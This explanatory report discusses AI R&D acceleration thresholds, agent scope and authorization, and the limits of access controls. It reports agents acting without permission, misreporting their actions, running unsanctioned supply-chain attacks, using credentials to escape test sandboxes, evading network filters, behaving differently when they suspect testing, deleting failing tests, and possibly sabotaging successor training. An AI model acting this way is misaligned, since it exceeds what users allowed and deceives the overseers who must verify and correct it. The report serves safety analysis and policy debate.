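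The threshold of 2 lies inside METR's interval. A company could decide in advance whether to treat the threshold as met when the upper end of the interval passes 2, which has happened, or only when the lower end does, which has not. Anthropic's definition doesn't specify which, and the company writes that it can't yet say in detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold.

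As a result, people who looked at similar evidence disagreed. Zinner (2026) traces the dispute in a newsletter article, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2, while METR calculated 1.97 from figures in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold, though most of the researchers involved leaned against that view. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, read METR's later public report and concluded that Anthropic had crossed it. She works at METR but was writing for herself and had not seen the unredacted version.

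On November 10, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. According to a system card dated the day before, Anthropic's newest model did not meet the threshold. Both statements can be true, since the system card covers a single model and the statement to investors relies on a forecast. Outsiders can't check that forecast. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that AI is speeding up the company's research but "it's hard to say exactly how much".

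### Authorized scope and GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model meant to do complex work with little supervision. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (Rai 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In internal tests, the model sometimes continued without asking the user for permission, used outside tools when that was unsafe, and misreported what it had done.

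Part of "scope" is easy to state. If $A$ is the set of actions a user permits, such as editing the files in one folder, contacting two named servers and spending up to $50, the rule is:

$$G\,[\,\text{agent does } a \Rightarrow a\in A\,]$$

Ordinary software can check each tool call against the list, much as it checks information-flow labels, so enforcing the rule doesn't depend on how the model interprets it.

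That independence matters because a model can break a clear rule. The UK's AI Security Institute tested the earlier GPT-6 Astra in simulated cybersecurity exercises with OpenAI's usual safeguards switched off. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that the model carried out an unsanctioned software supply-chain attack in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. In some tests it did so even after testers told it that anything not listed was out of scope. At times it acknowledged in its reasoning that an action was out of scope but went ahead because the action seemed harmless or nobody had explicitly forbidden it. The model may have behaved differently because it suspected a simulation, but a clearer list of what was in scope would not have prevented these violations.

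The rest of scope concerns choices among permitted actions. Suppose a user asks an agent to make a program pass its tests and lets it edit any file in the project. The agent could fix the bug or delete the failing test. Both edits are in $A$, but the user wanted only the bug fix. A developer could forbid deleting tests, but that would also stop the agent from removing obsolete tests when a user wants them gone.

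Deciding when to ask for permission raises the same difficulty. The rule "Ask before every action that can't be undone" is nearly exact but leads to confirmation fatigue. "Ask whenever the user would want to be asked" is closer to what people mean but requires judgment. GPT-6.1 Astra had improved at persisting with difficult tasks, and Jain told the Wall Street Journal that it remains hard to balance persistence against staying in scope, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*.

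When an agent misreports its actions, the lie is easier to catch than most dishonesty because the computer logs what the agent does. If the agent has to list the files it changed and the tests it ran, software can compare the list with the log without anyone having to decide what the agent believes. A prose summary can still leave out the one change that matters, and then a person has to judge whether it is misleading.

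Developers can also count breaches. Anthropic tested its models in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox (an isolated computing environment). A model could solve most of the scenarios only by escaping. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39 percent of scenarios, and Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1 percent, or about 56 of them. But Mythos 5.2 said more often than earlier Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, so it may behave differently in real use.

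No such count covers hidden objectives. In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic bases its argument on a series of claims, such as that severe, undetected misalignment affecting a model's behavior everywhere is "very unlikely". These claims are people's estimates, supported by tests and past experience. In September, Anthropic raised its assessment of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations.

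### Whether strict limits on access would be enough

On one reading of this evidence, assessing any of the decisive properties requires judgment. Developers' thresholds contain words such as "significantly" and "plausible", and Anthropic recommends that companies make "a strong argument" for safety, which someone must then assess. A company may also be too lenient in judging its own case. METR (2026) concluded in May that Anthropic's previous risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because the report relied on a weak staff survey.

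The other reading is that people can prevent the worst outcomes without settling most of these questions. They could strictly limit a system's access to data, networks and actuators (the means by which it acts on the world, such as motors, laboratory machines or tool calls). An agent that can't reach a hospital's computers can't attack them, whatever its goals are. A DNA synthesizer that requires signed orders will reject an unsigned one whether a person or an AI sent it.

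The second reading is right when a computer can tell the dangerous act from the useful one. For example, a computer can detect a connection to an unlisted server, and a working filter would have blocked many of the oversteps described above. But a filter can fail, as one did on September 20, when an OpenAI agent that was supposed to train offline got through a gap in the network filtering and reached a public chatbot. A monitor raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the run continued for about two and a half hours.

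Limits on access do much less when the dangerous act looks the same as the useful one. A chatbot with no tools can still explain how to grow a virus or talk someone into a terrible decision, because people carry out the actions. Developers can restrict who may use it, but a thief who copies the weights escapes those restrictions. Anthropic's policy also describes AI systems that work inside AI companies and could influence how their successors are trained. Such a system would do this by writing training code and analyzing test results, which is the work the company wants from it. A list of permitted actions would have to include both, so safety would depend on reviewers who can recognize sabotage, or on the system having no hidden objective. A stricter list could exclude this work, but the system would then lose most of its value to the company.

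Exact limits can still help in those cases by giving people time. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that on November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve future ones. Software can enforce most of such a rule, although someone must decide whether fixing a bug in the training code counts as improving the next model. The wait helps only if people can find problems in that time, and 14 days is much shorter than the 11 weeks METR's investigation took. Amodei himself recommended 60 to 90 days.
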